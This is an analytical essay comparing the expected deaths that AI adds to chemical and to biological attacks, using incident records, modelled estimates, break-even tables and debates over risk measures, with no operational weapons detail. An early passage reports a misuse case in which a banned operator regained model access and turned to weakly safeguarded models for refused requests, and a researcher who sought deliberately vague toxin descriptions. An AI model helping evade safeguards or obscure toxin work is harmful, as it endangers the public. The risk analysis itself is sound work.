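Records of what people have asked AI systems to do could help estimate what AI adds to chemical attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. None of its six cases on conventional weapons or its five on biology involves a chemical attack.

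The two nearest cases involve toxins, which both treaties cover. In one, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding medicines. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme and asked for deliberately vague descriptions of some of them in progress reports. Anthropic does not assert that either scientist intended harm. Both had state support, so we can learn little from their cases about the individuals and small groups in the five-input frame.

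The lack of chemical cases is weak evidence against frequent, obvious attempts to use Claude for chemical weapons, and even weaker evidence against rare attempts or attempts with other models. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found, not a representative sample, and it sees only the use of its own models. Careful users also hide their purpose.

An analyst estimating the share of attacks stopped should not count every blocked request as a prevented attack, as one of the biological cases shows. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models. The operator regained access within days and later used models with weaker safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse. A lone attacker may not have that operator's technical skills or paying customers.

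### A range of possible additions

The evidence is too thin for a best estimate, but the frame can show what different assumptions imply. Each row of the table starts from the baseline of seven attacks a year and four deaths per attack.

| What AI changes | Attacks per year | Average deaths per attack | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Half again as many attacks | 10.5 | 4 | 14 |
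| Attacks twice as deadly | 7 | 8 | 28 |
| Both of these | 10.5 | 8 | 56 |
| One more attack per decade that kills 200 people | 7.1 | 6.8 | 20 |
| One more attack per century that kills 3,787 people | 7.01 | 9.4 | 38 |

The last row uses the official death toll of the Bhopal disaster. If AI raised the number and deadliness of ordinary attacks as in the fourth row, and also led to the two kinds of rare attack, it would add about 114 deaths a year. Judging by the experts' ratings, AI could plausibly give some help with planning, but the evidence doesn't show that it has removed the obstacles of getting materials and gaining practical skill. For the systems of late 2026, a reasonable estimate seems to be anywhere from almost no added deaths to about a hundred a year.

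The upper end depends heavily on the rarest attacks. If AI led to an attack on the scale of Bhopal once a decade instead of once a century, it would add about 379 deaths a year, several times as many as all the other changes in the table together. To improve the chemical estimate, an analyst should therefore concentrate on how likely a very large attack becomes with AI, even though most chemical attacks are small.

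## Combining the estimates: a worked comparison

By these estimates, attacks with transmissible agents cause roughly a hundred times as many expected deaths as chemical attacks. That result depends almost entirely on a kind of attack that has never happened. Without transmissible agents, chemical attacks cause far more expected deaths than biological attacks.

### The combined table

In the table, "recorded" numbers come from counts of real attacks and "modelled" numbers from Righetti's model. "Assumed" numbers are guesses, included to show what would follow if they were right.

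| Kind of attack | Case | Attacks per year | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Baseline | 7 (recorded) | 4 (recorded) | 28 |
| Chemical | With AI | 7–10.6 (assumed) | 4–13.4 (assumed) | 28–142 |
| Non-transmissible biological | Baseline | 0.8 (recorded) | 0.7 (recorded) | 0.6 |
| Non-transmissible biological | With AI | 0.8–1.2 (assumed) | 0.7–1.4 (assumed) | 0.6–1.7 |
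| Transmissible biological | Baseline | 0.008 (modelled) | 500,000 (modelled) | 4,000 |
| Transmissible biological | With AI | 0.056 (modelled) | 500,000 (modelled) | 28,000 |

The upper chemical figures combine more attacks, deadlier attacks and two kinds of rare, very large attack. The upper figures for non-transmissible agents use the same assumptions as those for ordinary chemical attacks, with 50% more attacks, each twice as deadly. The figure of 500,000 expected deaths per transmissible attack is a 20% chance of an epidemic multiplied by 2.5 million deaths if one occurs.

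The expected deaths in the transmissible rows lie between the published medians (2,000 at baseline and 14,000 with AI) and the rough means (8,000 and 58,000). AI adds 12,000 deaths a year by the medians or about 50,000 by the means. Most of the calculations below use 12,000, because chemical attacks can match the lower figure more easily.

Even the recorded numbers are incomplete. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a US government working draft, describes a 1984 food poisoning in Oregon that infected or sickened 751 people. Investigators took a year to recognise it as deliberate. Biological attacks are probably easier to miss than chemical ones, but the figures in the non-transmissible rows would have to be multiplied by nearly fifty to match the chemical baseline.

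### The break-even number

The break-even number is the number of extra chemical attacks per year that would cause as many deaths as AI adds on the biological side:

*N* = Δ*H*/*d*

Here Δ*H* is the extra expected deaths from biological attacks, and *d* is the number of deaths in each extra chemical attack. The next table gives *N* for four estimates of Δ*H*, two of them from the experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model.

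| Extra biological deaths per year | 4 deaths per attack | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the six experts' medians) | 500 | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 6,000 (all eleven reviewers' medians) | 1,500 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| 12,000 (Righetti's medians) | 3,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| 50,000 (rough means) | 12,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

Matching 12,000 deaths would take 1,200 extra chemical attacks a year that kill 10 people each. The recorded rate is seven a year, and the 2016 peak in the Global Terrorism Database was 32. Those 1,200 attacks in one year would be more than twice the 581 attempts to obtain any CBRN weapon that Righetti cites from about three decades of the CBRN Event Database.

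Fewer attacks would be needed if each killed more people, but larger attacks are also much further from anything on record. If each killed 100 people, there would have to be one every three days, and the deadliest chemical attack in the Global Terrorism Database killed 200. If each killed 1,000, one a month would be enough, although no chemical terrorist attack has killed that many. The experts' lower figure of 2,000 deaths a year would still require two attacks of that size every year.

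The formula assumes that AI does not change existing attacks. If AI also made the usual seven attacks a year kill 100 people each, they would account for 672 of the 12,000 deaths, and the number of extra attacks needed would fall only from 120 to 113.

### What would reverse the order

At the upper end of the chemical range, AI adds 114 deaths a year. The biological figure of 12,000 is 105 times as large. Each row below shows how much one input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the two figures to be equal.

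| Input | Starting value | Value that makes the additions equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 24,000 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 0.2% |
| Science graduates who would try, per million per year, with AI | 0.06 | 0.0006, with the other groups' rates cut equally |
| Chemical attacks per year, at 4 deaths each | 7 | 3,000 |
| Deaths per chemical attack, at 7 attacks a year | 4 | 1,700 |
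| Chemical attacks as deadly as the Bhopal disaster | None | 3 a year |

The biological values in the last column all fall outside the ranges that Righetti considers likely. The 90% range for deaths in an epidemic starts at 100,000, and the range for the chance of starting one is 10% to 40%. Willingness to try is the least certain input, but the low end of its range for science graduates at baseline is still about a tenth of the central estimate.

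Several inputs could be too high at once. If willingness were a tenth of the estimate, the chance of an epidemic were half the estimate, and the death toll were 100,000, the deaths AI adds through biological attacks would fall to about 24 a year. That combination is possible but unlikely. At the low ends of Righetti's ranges for the final result, AI raises the yearly toll from 146 deaths to 1,200. The difference between the two low ends is only a rough estimate of the increase, but it is still about nine times the upper chemical figure.

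The effect of AI itself is the exception. If AI gives would-be attackers no practical help with viruses and makes nobody more willing to try, it adds no deaths from biological attacks, so even a small increase in deaths from chemical attacks would be larger. The laboratory trial with novices could not rule out this possibility.

But very little help from AI would restore the original order. Raising science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 2% adds about 400 deaths a year on the scale used here, so a rise from 1% to 1.3% would match the upper chemical figure. A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect a rise that small by the usual statistical standards. Trials can therefore show whether AI adds a lot of biological risk, but a trial of realistic size can't show that it adds less biological risk than chemical risk.

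### Rarer epidemics, or none

The table shows how the model's results change if an epidemic attack is less likely than Righetti estimates, both with and without AI. The first figure in each cell comes from the medians and the second from the rough means.

| Assumption | Baseline deaths per year | Deaths added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's probability | 2,000 / 8,000 | 12,000 / 50,000 |
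| A tenth of it | 200 / 800 | 1,200 / 5,000 |
| A hundredth of it | 20 / 80 | 120 / 500 |
| Chemical attacks, for comparison | 28 | 0–114 |

Cutting the estimated chance of an epidemic tenfold still leaves biological attacks ahead. After a hundredfold cut, the median harms are level, but the mean is still higher for biological attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would then be about 0.01%, or one in roughly 10,000 years. Anyone who accepts that figure must doubt more than AI's effect, because it implies a baseline less than a tenth of the lowest value in Righetti's range.

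Leaving out transmissible agents reverses the ranking and puts chemical attacks first. In the record, chemical attacks caused an average of 28 deaths a year and non-transmissible biological attacks 0.6, a ratio of nearly 50 to one. If AI made both kinds of attack 50% more frequent and twice as deadly, the ratio would stay the same.

But that ratio also depends on which attacks happen to be in the record. The US Office of Technology Assessment's lowest estimate of deaths from a large anthrax attack on Washington was 130,000. One such attack every 4,600 years would add 28 expected deaths a year, as many as all recorded chemical attacks caused per year on average. Chemical attacks therefore clearly have the higher expected harm only for people who think an anthrax attack on that scale would happen less than once every 4,600 years.

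### Figures that do not match

Much of the disagreement about the two risks could come from comparing figures of different kinds. The most serious mismatch is between a modelled biological figure and a historical chemical one, because only the model includes an attack that has never happened. Chemical attacks come out ahead by nearly 50 to 1 when both figures come from historical records, but biological attacks come out ahead by about 140 to 1 when only the biological figure is modelled.

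A fairer comparison also includes unprecedented chemical attacks. As of 2025, more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of a US facility using high-risk chemicals, according to a 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimates that if someone turned such chemicals into weapons, the harm could range from deaths within the facility to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion.

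If the worst chemical attack killed 100,000 people, AI would have to raise its yearly chance by 12 percentage points to add 12,000 expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that killed 2.5 million, a rise of about half a percentage point would be enough. Including unprecedented events on both sides narrows the gap, but the chemical disaster still has to be 25 times as likely as the epidemic to cause as many expected deaths.

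The chemical baseline of 28 is a mean, so the right comparison is with the biological mean of 8,000, not the median of 2,000. Comparing it with the median makes the gap four times too small. Using medians for both would distort the comparison more, because the median chemical attack kills nobody and the chemical total would be zero.

Counting safeguards for only one type of attack can also distort the comparison. The estimate of 12,000 deaths from biological attacks assumes no new safeguards, and the 90% reduction that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected would lower it to 1,200. Dividing that by the chemical estimate of 114 deaths, which doesn't account for safeguards, lowers the ratio from 105 to about 10. If safeguards also cut chemical deaths by 90%, the chemical estimate would fall to about 11 and the ratio would return to 105.

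The comparison should include uneven safeguards when they reflect the real situation. A company that already protects its models well against biological misuse should compare the remaining harm from chemical and biological attacks before deciding where to focus next. Which risk would be larger without safeguards is a separate question.

The estimates must also assume the same level of AI capability. The figure of 12,000 deaths applies to AI that passes Righetti's thresholds, while the chemical range of 0 to 114 applies to the systems of late 2026, so the two can be compared only if those systems pass the thresholds.

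### Displacement

The calculations so far treat chemical and biological attackers as separate groups. But someone who cannot get one weapon may turn to the other, which is known as displacement. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that terrorists pick the best agent and target for their goals within the limits they perceive. A safeguard changes those limits, so it can also change which agent and target they pick.

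Biological safeguards would keep most of their benefit even if they led attackers to switch from viruses to chemicals. At Righetti's rates, about five people a year would try to make a virus with AI's help, and most would fail. If all five instead carried out chemical attacks of average deadliness, about 20 more people would die each year. Even if each attack killed 200 people, about 1,000 would die, a twelfth of the 12,000 deaths the safeguards could prevent.

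Displacement in the other direction, from chemical to biological attacks, is more dangerous. Stopping an average chemical attack saves four lives. In the model, someone without a science degree but with enough money for the equipment has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being able to make and use a virus. With 500,000 expected deaths per attack, each attempt by such a person would cause about 130 deaths on average. If more than 3% of blocked chemical attackers tried to make a virus instead, their attempts would be expected to cause more deaths than the blocking prevented. With AI at the model's thresholds, this would happen if more than 0.3% switched.

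The real share may well be below either figure, because many chemical attackers lack the money and others would choose a simpler weapon or avoid a contagious one. But the calculation is a reason not to tighten chemical safeguards while leaving biological ones weak.

### The US government's assessments

For two decades, DHS has tried to put chemical and biological attacks on one scale. A presidential directive in 2004 led to regular assessments of biological threats, and another in 2007 required a single assessment of all CBRN threats. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) lists three biological assessments between 2006 and 2010, chemical assessments in 2008 and 2010, and integrated ones in 2008 and 2011. DHS calculated the results from millions of hypothetical attacks, combining the likelihood of each with its consequences. It classified all the reports.

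In *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology*, Bennett (2008), the programme's manager, promised that the integrated assessment would provide "direct comparisons" across types of weapon, but the chart illustrating the comparison used invented data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised the earlier biological assessment for not indicating how worrying bioterrorism was relative to other threats.

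In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, found deeper problems in the 2006 assessment: mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues, who sat on the committee, add that the disease models needed inputs that no one had measured, which made the results look more precise than they were.

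Parnell and colleagues objected mainly that DHS had modeled terrorist attacks as random events, like earthquakes. Experts assigned a fixed probability to each choice of target and agent, and the model multiplied these probabilities along every path to an attack. Parnell and colleagues argued that the same method would have rated the attacks of September 2001 as insignificant, because the chance of terrorists choosing those buildings and that weapon would have seemed tiny.

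A small figure for one path can be correct even if the total over all paths is large. The objection's stronger point is that attackers respond to opportunities, so the probabilities change when a weapon becomes easier to use. Righetti tries to allow for this by assuming that AI would double the willingness of less-trained people to attack.

The committee advised DHS not to extend the 2006 method to an integrated assessment. DHS's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* welcomed the review and promised to take up its credible, substantiated points. DHS still issued another integrated assessment in 2011.

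*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (DHS, 2011) used figures from that assessment to rank chemical and biological attacks alongside floods, pandemics and other disasters, using events per year and consequences per event. DHS considered its comparisons reliable only to within a factor of about ten. That would be precise enough to detect a hundredfold gap between chemical and biological attacks, but the results for both are secret. DHS also acknowledged that the method left out changes in terrorists' tactics, so it could not capture displacement.

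Publishing the numbers would not fully settle the comparison. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* included both contagious and non-contagious agents in its biological category and put chemical and biological attacks on food in a separate category. Its frequencies covered only successful attacks, so multiplying them by the deaths per attempt would underestimate total deaths.

RAND (2010) also listed chemical and biological attacks separately in a comparison of hazards for DHS. In its report on the method, RAND put the summaries of each hazard in a restricted volume.

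### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document. It includes risk ratings but not the full assessment behind them. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each risk receives a likelihood band and an impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). For malicious acts, the likelihood covers the next two years.

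The guide gives three entries for CBRN attacks. Its chart rates one as catastrophic with a likelihood below 1%, one as significant at 1–5%, and one as limited at 5–25%. All three have the same label, so readers cannot use the chart to rank chemical against biological attacks. A local register from Staffordshire Prepared (2026) divides CBRN attacks into smaller, medium and larger, with no separate entries for each kind of agent.

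Earlier editions also put the most harmful attacks in the top impact category. The 2023 register rated the impact of a larger-scale CBRN attack as catastrophic and its likelihood as 1–5%, The Record reported. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in that edition, noted that the UK had experienced two smaller deliberate CBRN incidents but never a large-scale one. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) reported that the 2025 register rated large-scale CBRN incidents as less likely than a pandemic.

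The bands are too broad for estimating expected deaths. A "moderate" impact can mean up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An event that would kill 200 people and has a 5–25% chance of happening over two years has an expected toll of 5 to 25 deaths a year. The impact score also reflects the worst of seven kinds of consequence, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean many deaths.

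The register also excludes highly unlikely extremes, because each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This makes sense for planning hospital beds and stockpiles, but a large part of an epidemic's expected harm comes from those extremes.

Righetti plots the epidemic risk on a version of the UK chart. The worldwide chance of an epidemic over two years is about 0.3% at baseline and 2.1% with AI, a sevenfold rise that moves it up one band, from 0.2–1% to 1–5%. Chemical attacks already happen several times a year worldwide, so they are in the top band (over 25%) and would stay there even if AI made them ten times as common.

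## Choosing between expected harm and the tail

Expected harm includes the tail, so switching from a focus on the tail to expected harm adds small chemical attacks to the comparison without removing any biological harm. How much this narrows the gap between chemical and biological harm depends on how many people the small attacks kill.

In the worked comparison, if only attacks with at least 10,000 deaths count, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks and none through chemical ones. Counting every death adds at most 114 expected deaths a year to the chemical total, which reduces the difference between the two totals by less than 1%.

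Counting only events above a minimum size can also leave out deaths from biological attacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example of this focus on the tail. It reports 272 experts' estimates of the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. The experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks. If deaths per epidemic follow a log-normal curve with 90% of outcomes between 100,000 and 10 million, a minimum of a million deaths would exclude half of all epidemics but only 8% of the expected deaths. A minimum of 10 million would exclude 95% of epidemics and 60% of the expected deaths.

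### Measures that give large events more weight

An analyst who thinks large events deserve extra weight can still account for small ones by using the exceedance curve, which shows both. In the invented pair of risks, 100 chemical attacks a year kill 100 people each, and an epidemic that kills a million has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chemical curve stays at 100 events a year up to 100 deaths, then drops to zero. The epidemic's curve stays at 0.01 events a year up to a million deaths. The areas under the two curves are equal.

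Safety regulators often call this an FN-curve and compare it with a limit line. The curve should not rise above the line at any point, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains. A common form of the limit is

*C*(*n*) = *L*/*n*^*α*

where *C*(*n*) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of events with at least *n* deaths, *L* sets the height of the line and *α* its steepness. When *α* is 1, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on the line, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. With *L* at 10,000, the invented chemical attacks and the invented epidemic would both just touch it. When *α* is 2, an event ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, and the epidemic then exceeds any given limit by 10,000 times as much as the chemical attacks do.

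Another measure is the average death toll in the worst 1% of years. The invented epidemic happens in exactly those years, so its average is a million deaths. If the chemical attacks are independent, their number varies little from year to year. The worst 1% of years would average about 128 attacks instead of 100, with about 12,800 deaths.

The average death toll in the worst 1% of years is a safer measure than the death toll that only one year in 100 exceeds. For epidemics, the second measure would be zero at Righetti's baseline, where the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. With AI the chance is 1.05%, and the measure would jump to the toll of a small epidemic. The average doesn't jump this way, because it counts epidemics in proportion to their share of the worst years. But it stops rising once the yearly chance passes 1%. If every epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the average would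 be 2.5 million whether the chance was 1% or 5%.

The most flexible measure raises the deaths in each attack to a power before adding up:

*W* = Σ *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*^*p*

When *p* is 1, this is expected harm. A higher *p* makes each death count for more when many people die together, and a lower *p* makes it count for less. At *p* = 1.2, the invented chemical attacks score 100 × 100^1.2, or about 25,100, while the epidemic scores 0.01 × 1,000,000^1.2, or about 158,500, which makes it 6.3 times worse than the chemical attacks. At *p* = 0.8, the chemical attacks are worse by the same factor.

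| Measure | Chemical attacks | Epidemic | Epidemic ÷ chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 12,800 | 1,000,000 | 78 |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 25,100 | 158,500 | 6.3 |
| Deaths to the power 0.8 | 3,980 | 631 | 0.16 |

The two risks cause the same number of deaths in the long run, so any value other than 1 in the last column comes from the choice of measure. A small change in the exponent matters because the epidemic kills 10,000 times as many people as one chemical attack. Changing the exponent by 0.2, for example, changes the value by a factor of 10,000^0.2, or about 6.3.

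*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to set a limit on acceptable risk, as a single expected value or as a set of likelihoods paired with severities, and reports that the second seems much more common. But to rank two risks whose likelihood-severity curves cross, someone still has to decide how much rare large events matter relative to frequent small ones.

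### Harm per event and harm per year

Any measure that gives extra weight to larger events needs a rule for what counts as one event. Suppose ten people poison crowds on the same day and each kills 100. If the measure raises each event's death toll to the power of 1.2, the total score is 2,512 when they count as ten attacks and 3,981 when they count as one coordinated attack. The expected-harm total is 1,000 deaths either way. It is far from obvious whether the 2001 anthrax letters, or a campaign like Islamic State's, should count as one event or many.

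Applying the power to each year's total avoids that decision, but it narrows the gap. With a power of 1.2, the invented epidemic is 2.5 times worse than the chemical attacks, down from 6.3. The better unit depends on why size matters. Hospitals overflow when many patients arrive in one place within days, which favours counting by event. Damage to an economy or to trust in a government may build up over a year of smaller attacks, so yearly totals may suit those harms better.

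When harm is counted by year, it also matters whether attacks are independent. If they are, the invented chemical example would have between 80 and 120 attacks in about 95% of years. A shared cause, such as one widely available AI model, could make many more attacks happen in the same year. Suppose a model pushes the number of attacks to 550 in one year out of ten, and other years have 50. The average is still 100 attacks and 10,000 deaths a year, but the worst 1% of years average about 59,000 deaths instead of 12,800.

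Expected harm stays the same because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts are correlated. This makes it a convenient basis for AI risk limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding up the extra expected harm over every route to an attack, then multiplying by a factor for how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and may be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Such a model is also the most likely shared cause of a lasting wave of attacks, since its developer cannot recall the copies.

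A limit on deaths per event would miss a wave of small chemical attacks, however many people they killed in total. People who worry mainly about catastrophes therefore have a reason to watch small attacks too. But it would take an enormous number of attacks to kill as many people as a large epidemic. At 100 deaths per attack, killing a million people in a year would take 10,000 attacks. At the recorded average of four deaths per attack, even a hundredfold rise from seven attacks a year would cause only 2,800 deaths a year.

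### Reasons to weight catastrophes more heavily

According to *Homeland security* (Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller, 2011), governments are normally risk-neutral, but many decision-makers become risk-averse when an event is rare and its consequences dire. The economists List and Mason ran experiments with chief executives and conclude that standard expected utility theory substantially understates what society would pay to reduce small risks of large losses. These findings describe what people prefer, which doesn't settle whether a government should share that preference.

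The best reason for prioritizing the tail is that some losses are permanent. A country can rebuild after an attack that kills thousands. If an epidemic killed so many people that food supply, medicine and government failed, many more would die from the collapse, and the society might never recover. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss that a count of present deaths leaves out.

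COVID-19 had killed 3.5 million people by mid-2021, more than the 2.5 million in Righetti's central estimate, and no country's institutions collapsed as a result. The argument for giving epidemics extra weight because they could cause collapse therefore applies to epidemics many times larger than the one that dominates the worked comparison. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 reflects this argument poorly, because it adds weight from the second death onward. Each death in an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would count 19 times as much as a single killing.

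If a collapse would cause further deaths, an analyst can estimate them and include them in the severity of the event. Expected harm then includes those deaths without any special weighting, and also raising the total to a power would count them twice. Only losses other than deaths, such as future generations that would never be born, need to be considered separately in the comparison.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a different case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that uncertainty about the structure of a problem makes the tail of a forecast fatter, even after we learn from data. Suppose an outbreak has a median toll of 1,000 deaths, and the toll follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with each standard deviation a factor of ten. A toll above 10 million would be four standard deviations above the median, with a chance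 of about 0.003%. Now suppose we don't know the standard deviation, and on the logarithmic scale it is equally likely to be half as large or one and a half times as large. The chance of more than 10 million deaths, averaged over the two cases, is about 0.19%, sixty times higher, although the median is the same.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise as events become more extreme. If damages rise faster than probabilities fall, the largest possible events dominate the expected loss. Weitzman had in mind climate damage with essentially no upper limit, whereas the size of the world's population limits an epidemic's toll.

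The economist William Nordhaus criticised the 2009 paper, and Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman's argument is useful for ranking chemical and biological attacks even if one rejects his view of climate policy. It gives a reason to include unlikely, very large epidemics when calculating expected harm, but not to give each death in them extra weight.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible, but again most of the argument doesn't go beyond expected harm. One ground is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, a mistake that a careful calculation of expected harm corrects. Another is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, which is a reason to act sooner on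 any long-term risk. Only the remaining ground, the distinction between risks with known probabilities and uncertainty without them, goes beyond expected harm, because expected harm can't be calculated if nobody can give a probability to multiply by the death toll.

In AI safety, arguments for focusing on the tail often begin with testing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a system can perform excellently on average and still have rare, severe failures. It argues that when losses have a long-tailed distribution, the tail matters rather than the mean, and cites nuclear regulators, who require several layers of protection instead of relying on an expected outcome. This is a strong objection to average test scores, which barely change if one answer in 10,000 is disastrous. It is weaker against expected harm, because that measure already weights a disaster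 by the number of people it would kill.

### Reasons to count every death equally

The main argument for neutrality is that a government with limited money should save as many lives as it can. Weighting by size can lead it to save fewer. In the invented pair, suppose one programme would stop all the chemical attacks and save 10,000 lives a year, while another would slightly reduce the chance of the epidemic and save 1,600 a year on average. With a power of 1.2, the second programme scores higher, even though it would save 8,400 fewer lives a year on average. Anyone who defends that weighting has to explain why deaths in smaller attacks should count for less.

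Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject the power formula for another reason. Many proposals at the time used this formula, which makes the social cost of an accident depend on *N*^*α*, where *N* is the number of deaths and *α* is usually above 1. Drawing on several empirical studies, they argue that no function of *N* is well enough justified, because an accident's impact depends largely on what it signals about the future. An accident that kills few people can have immense consequences if it makes people expect more and worse accidents.

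Both biological and chemical attacks can matter far beyond their death tolls. The anthrax letters killed five people and changed American biodefence spending for years. A nerve-agent attack that an amateur carried out with a chatbot's help could also have wider effects, because it would be evidence that others could do the same. An analyst can partly account for these effects by estimating how one successful attack would change the number of later attempts. This gives more weight to chemical attacks that reveal a new danger, but not to poisonings in general.

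Limit lines have a more technical fault. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that they can give unreasonable and inconsistent answers, and prefer to minimise average harm. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with two systems:

- One has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each.
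- The other has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 people each.

Both systems just touch the limit line 1/*n*, so each is barely tolerable. Together they should be barely tolerable under a limit twice as high, 2/*n*. But their combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11 a year, only 55% of the limit of 0.2. At 100 deaths, it is 50% of the limit. Grouping the systems makes them look much safer, although neither has changed.

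The same thing happens with the invented chemical attacks and epidemic. Each could be exactly at its limit when judged separately, but a company that combined them under a doubled limit would be at about half of that limit. This happens because the test uses only the point where a curve comes closest to the line. Power weighting avoids the problem because the scores of two risks add up to the score of the pair. Evans and Verlander's inconsistency argument therefore counts against limit lines, and someone who wants to give catastrophes extra weight can accept it and use a power instead.

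The costliest example of worst-case thinking may be American spending on homeland security after 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, argue that officials focused on the worst scenarios and neglected their probability. They describe how the Department of Homeland Security scored targets, giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and adding up to 20 for likelihood. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and none for likelihood would rank above one with 50 and 20, even though nobody would attack it. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them would have given the first target a score of zero.

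To test the spending, they calculate its benefit as

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses × reduction in risk

They assume that an extra $75 billion a year in spending removed 45% of the risk. The spending would break even only if, without it, there would be 1,667 successful attacks a year costing $100 million each, or 167 costing $1 billion each. Both rates are far higher than any in the record of terrorism in the United States. They conclude that the increase in spending was excessive.

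But the same calculation gives a different answer for extreme losses. With a $5 trillion loss, their figure for a nuclear explosion in a dense part of a city, one attack in 30 years would be enough to justify the spending. Their method weights each loss by its probability, so rare catastrophes still count.

In the worked comparison, expected harm supports putting biological safeguards first. At Righetti's value per death, preventing 45% of the deaths AI adds would be worth roughly $45 billion a year for biological attacks and at most $0.4 billion for chemical attacks. Mueller and Stewart would probably question the estimated probability of a biological attack before accepting the $45 billion figure, since they think officials regularly exaggerate what terrorists can do.

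### Tiny and poorly known probabilities

It is awkward to base a ranking on a probability that nobody can check. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills all 8 billion people is one in a million. Its expected harm is 8,000 deaths a year, far above the chemical total. If the chance were one in 100 million, the figure would be 80. Nobody could use records or experiments to tell which chance is right, yet the choice between them would decide the ranking. Someone could rank almost any danger first by imagining a catastrophic version of it and assigning that version a small probability.

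AI risk researchers acknowledge much of the difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values that go into them, and that there are few methods for assigning the scenarios probabilities. Anterola and colleagues chose expected harm as their measure but found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to set a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions about AI without determining them.

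Past warnings about terrorism are a further reason for doubt. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart recall that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. That implies a 91% chance of at least one explosion in eleven years, but none happened. This is strong evidence against an estimate of 20% a year, but hardly any evidence against 1%.

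They also answer critics who say that terrorism is too uneven to analyse. They note that tornado deaths vary up to twentyfold from year to year, yet analysts can still study them sensibly. The comparison works for bombings and most chemical attacks. It is weaker for epidemics because analysts can learn from many severe tornado years, but the record of terrorism contains no epidemics.

For biological attacks, the estimated probabilities are not tiny, which is the most direct reply to the objection. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, the chance of an epidemic over a decade is about 1.5%, and at 1.05% a year it is about 10%. People insure their homes against less likely events. The ranking also doesn't depend on extinction or billions of deaths, since the central estimate uses 2.5 million deaths, a toll that natural epidemics have exceeded more than once.

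Ignoring every probability below some cutoff would not work well either. A chance of 0.15% a year is about 0.0004% a day, so whether it falls below the cutoff depends on the unit of time. It also depends on how the risk is divided. Ten kinds of attack with a 0.09% yearly chance each would all fall below a cutoff of 0.1%, although the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is about 0.9%.

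A better way to account for the objection is to include the doubt in the calculation. If someone gives a 50% chance that Righetti's model is right and a 50% chance that AI adds no biological risk, the expected addition is 6,000 deaths a year. They would have to be 99% sure that AI adds nothing for the expected addition to fall to about the highest chemical figure.

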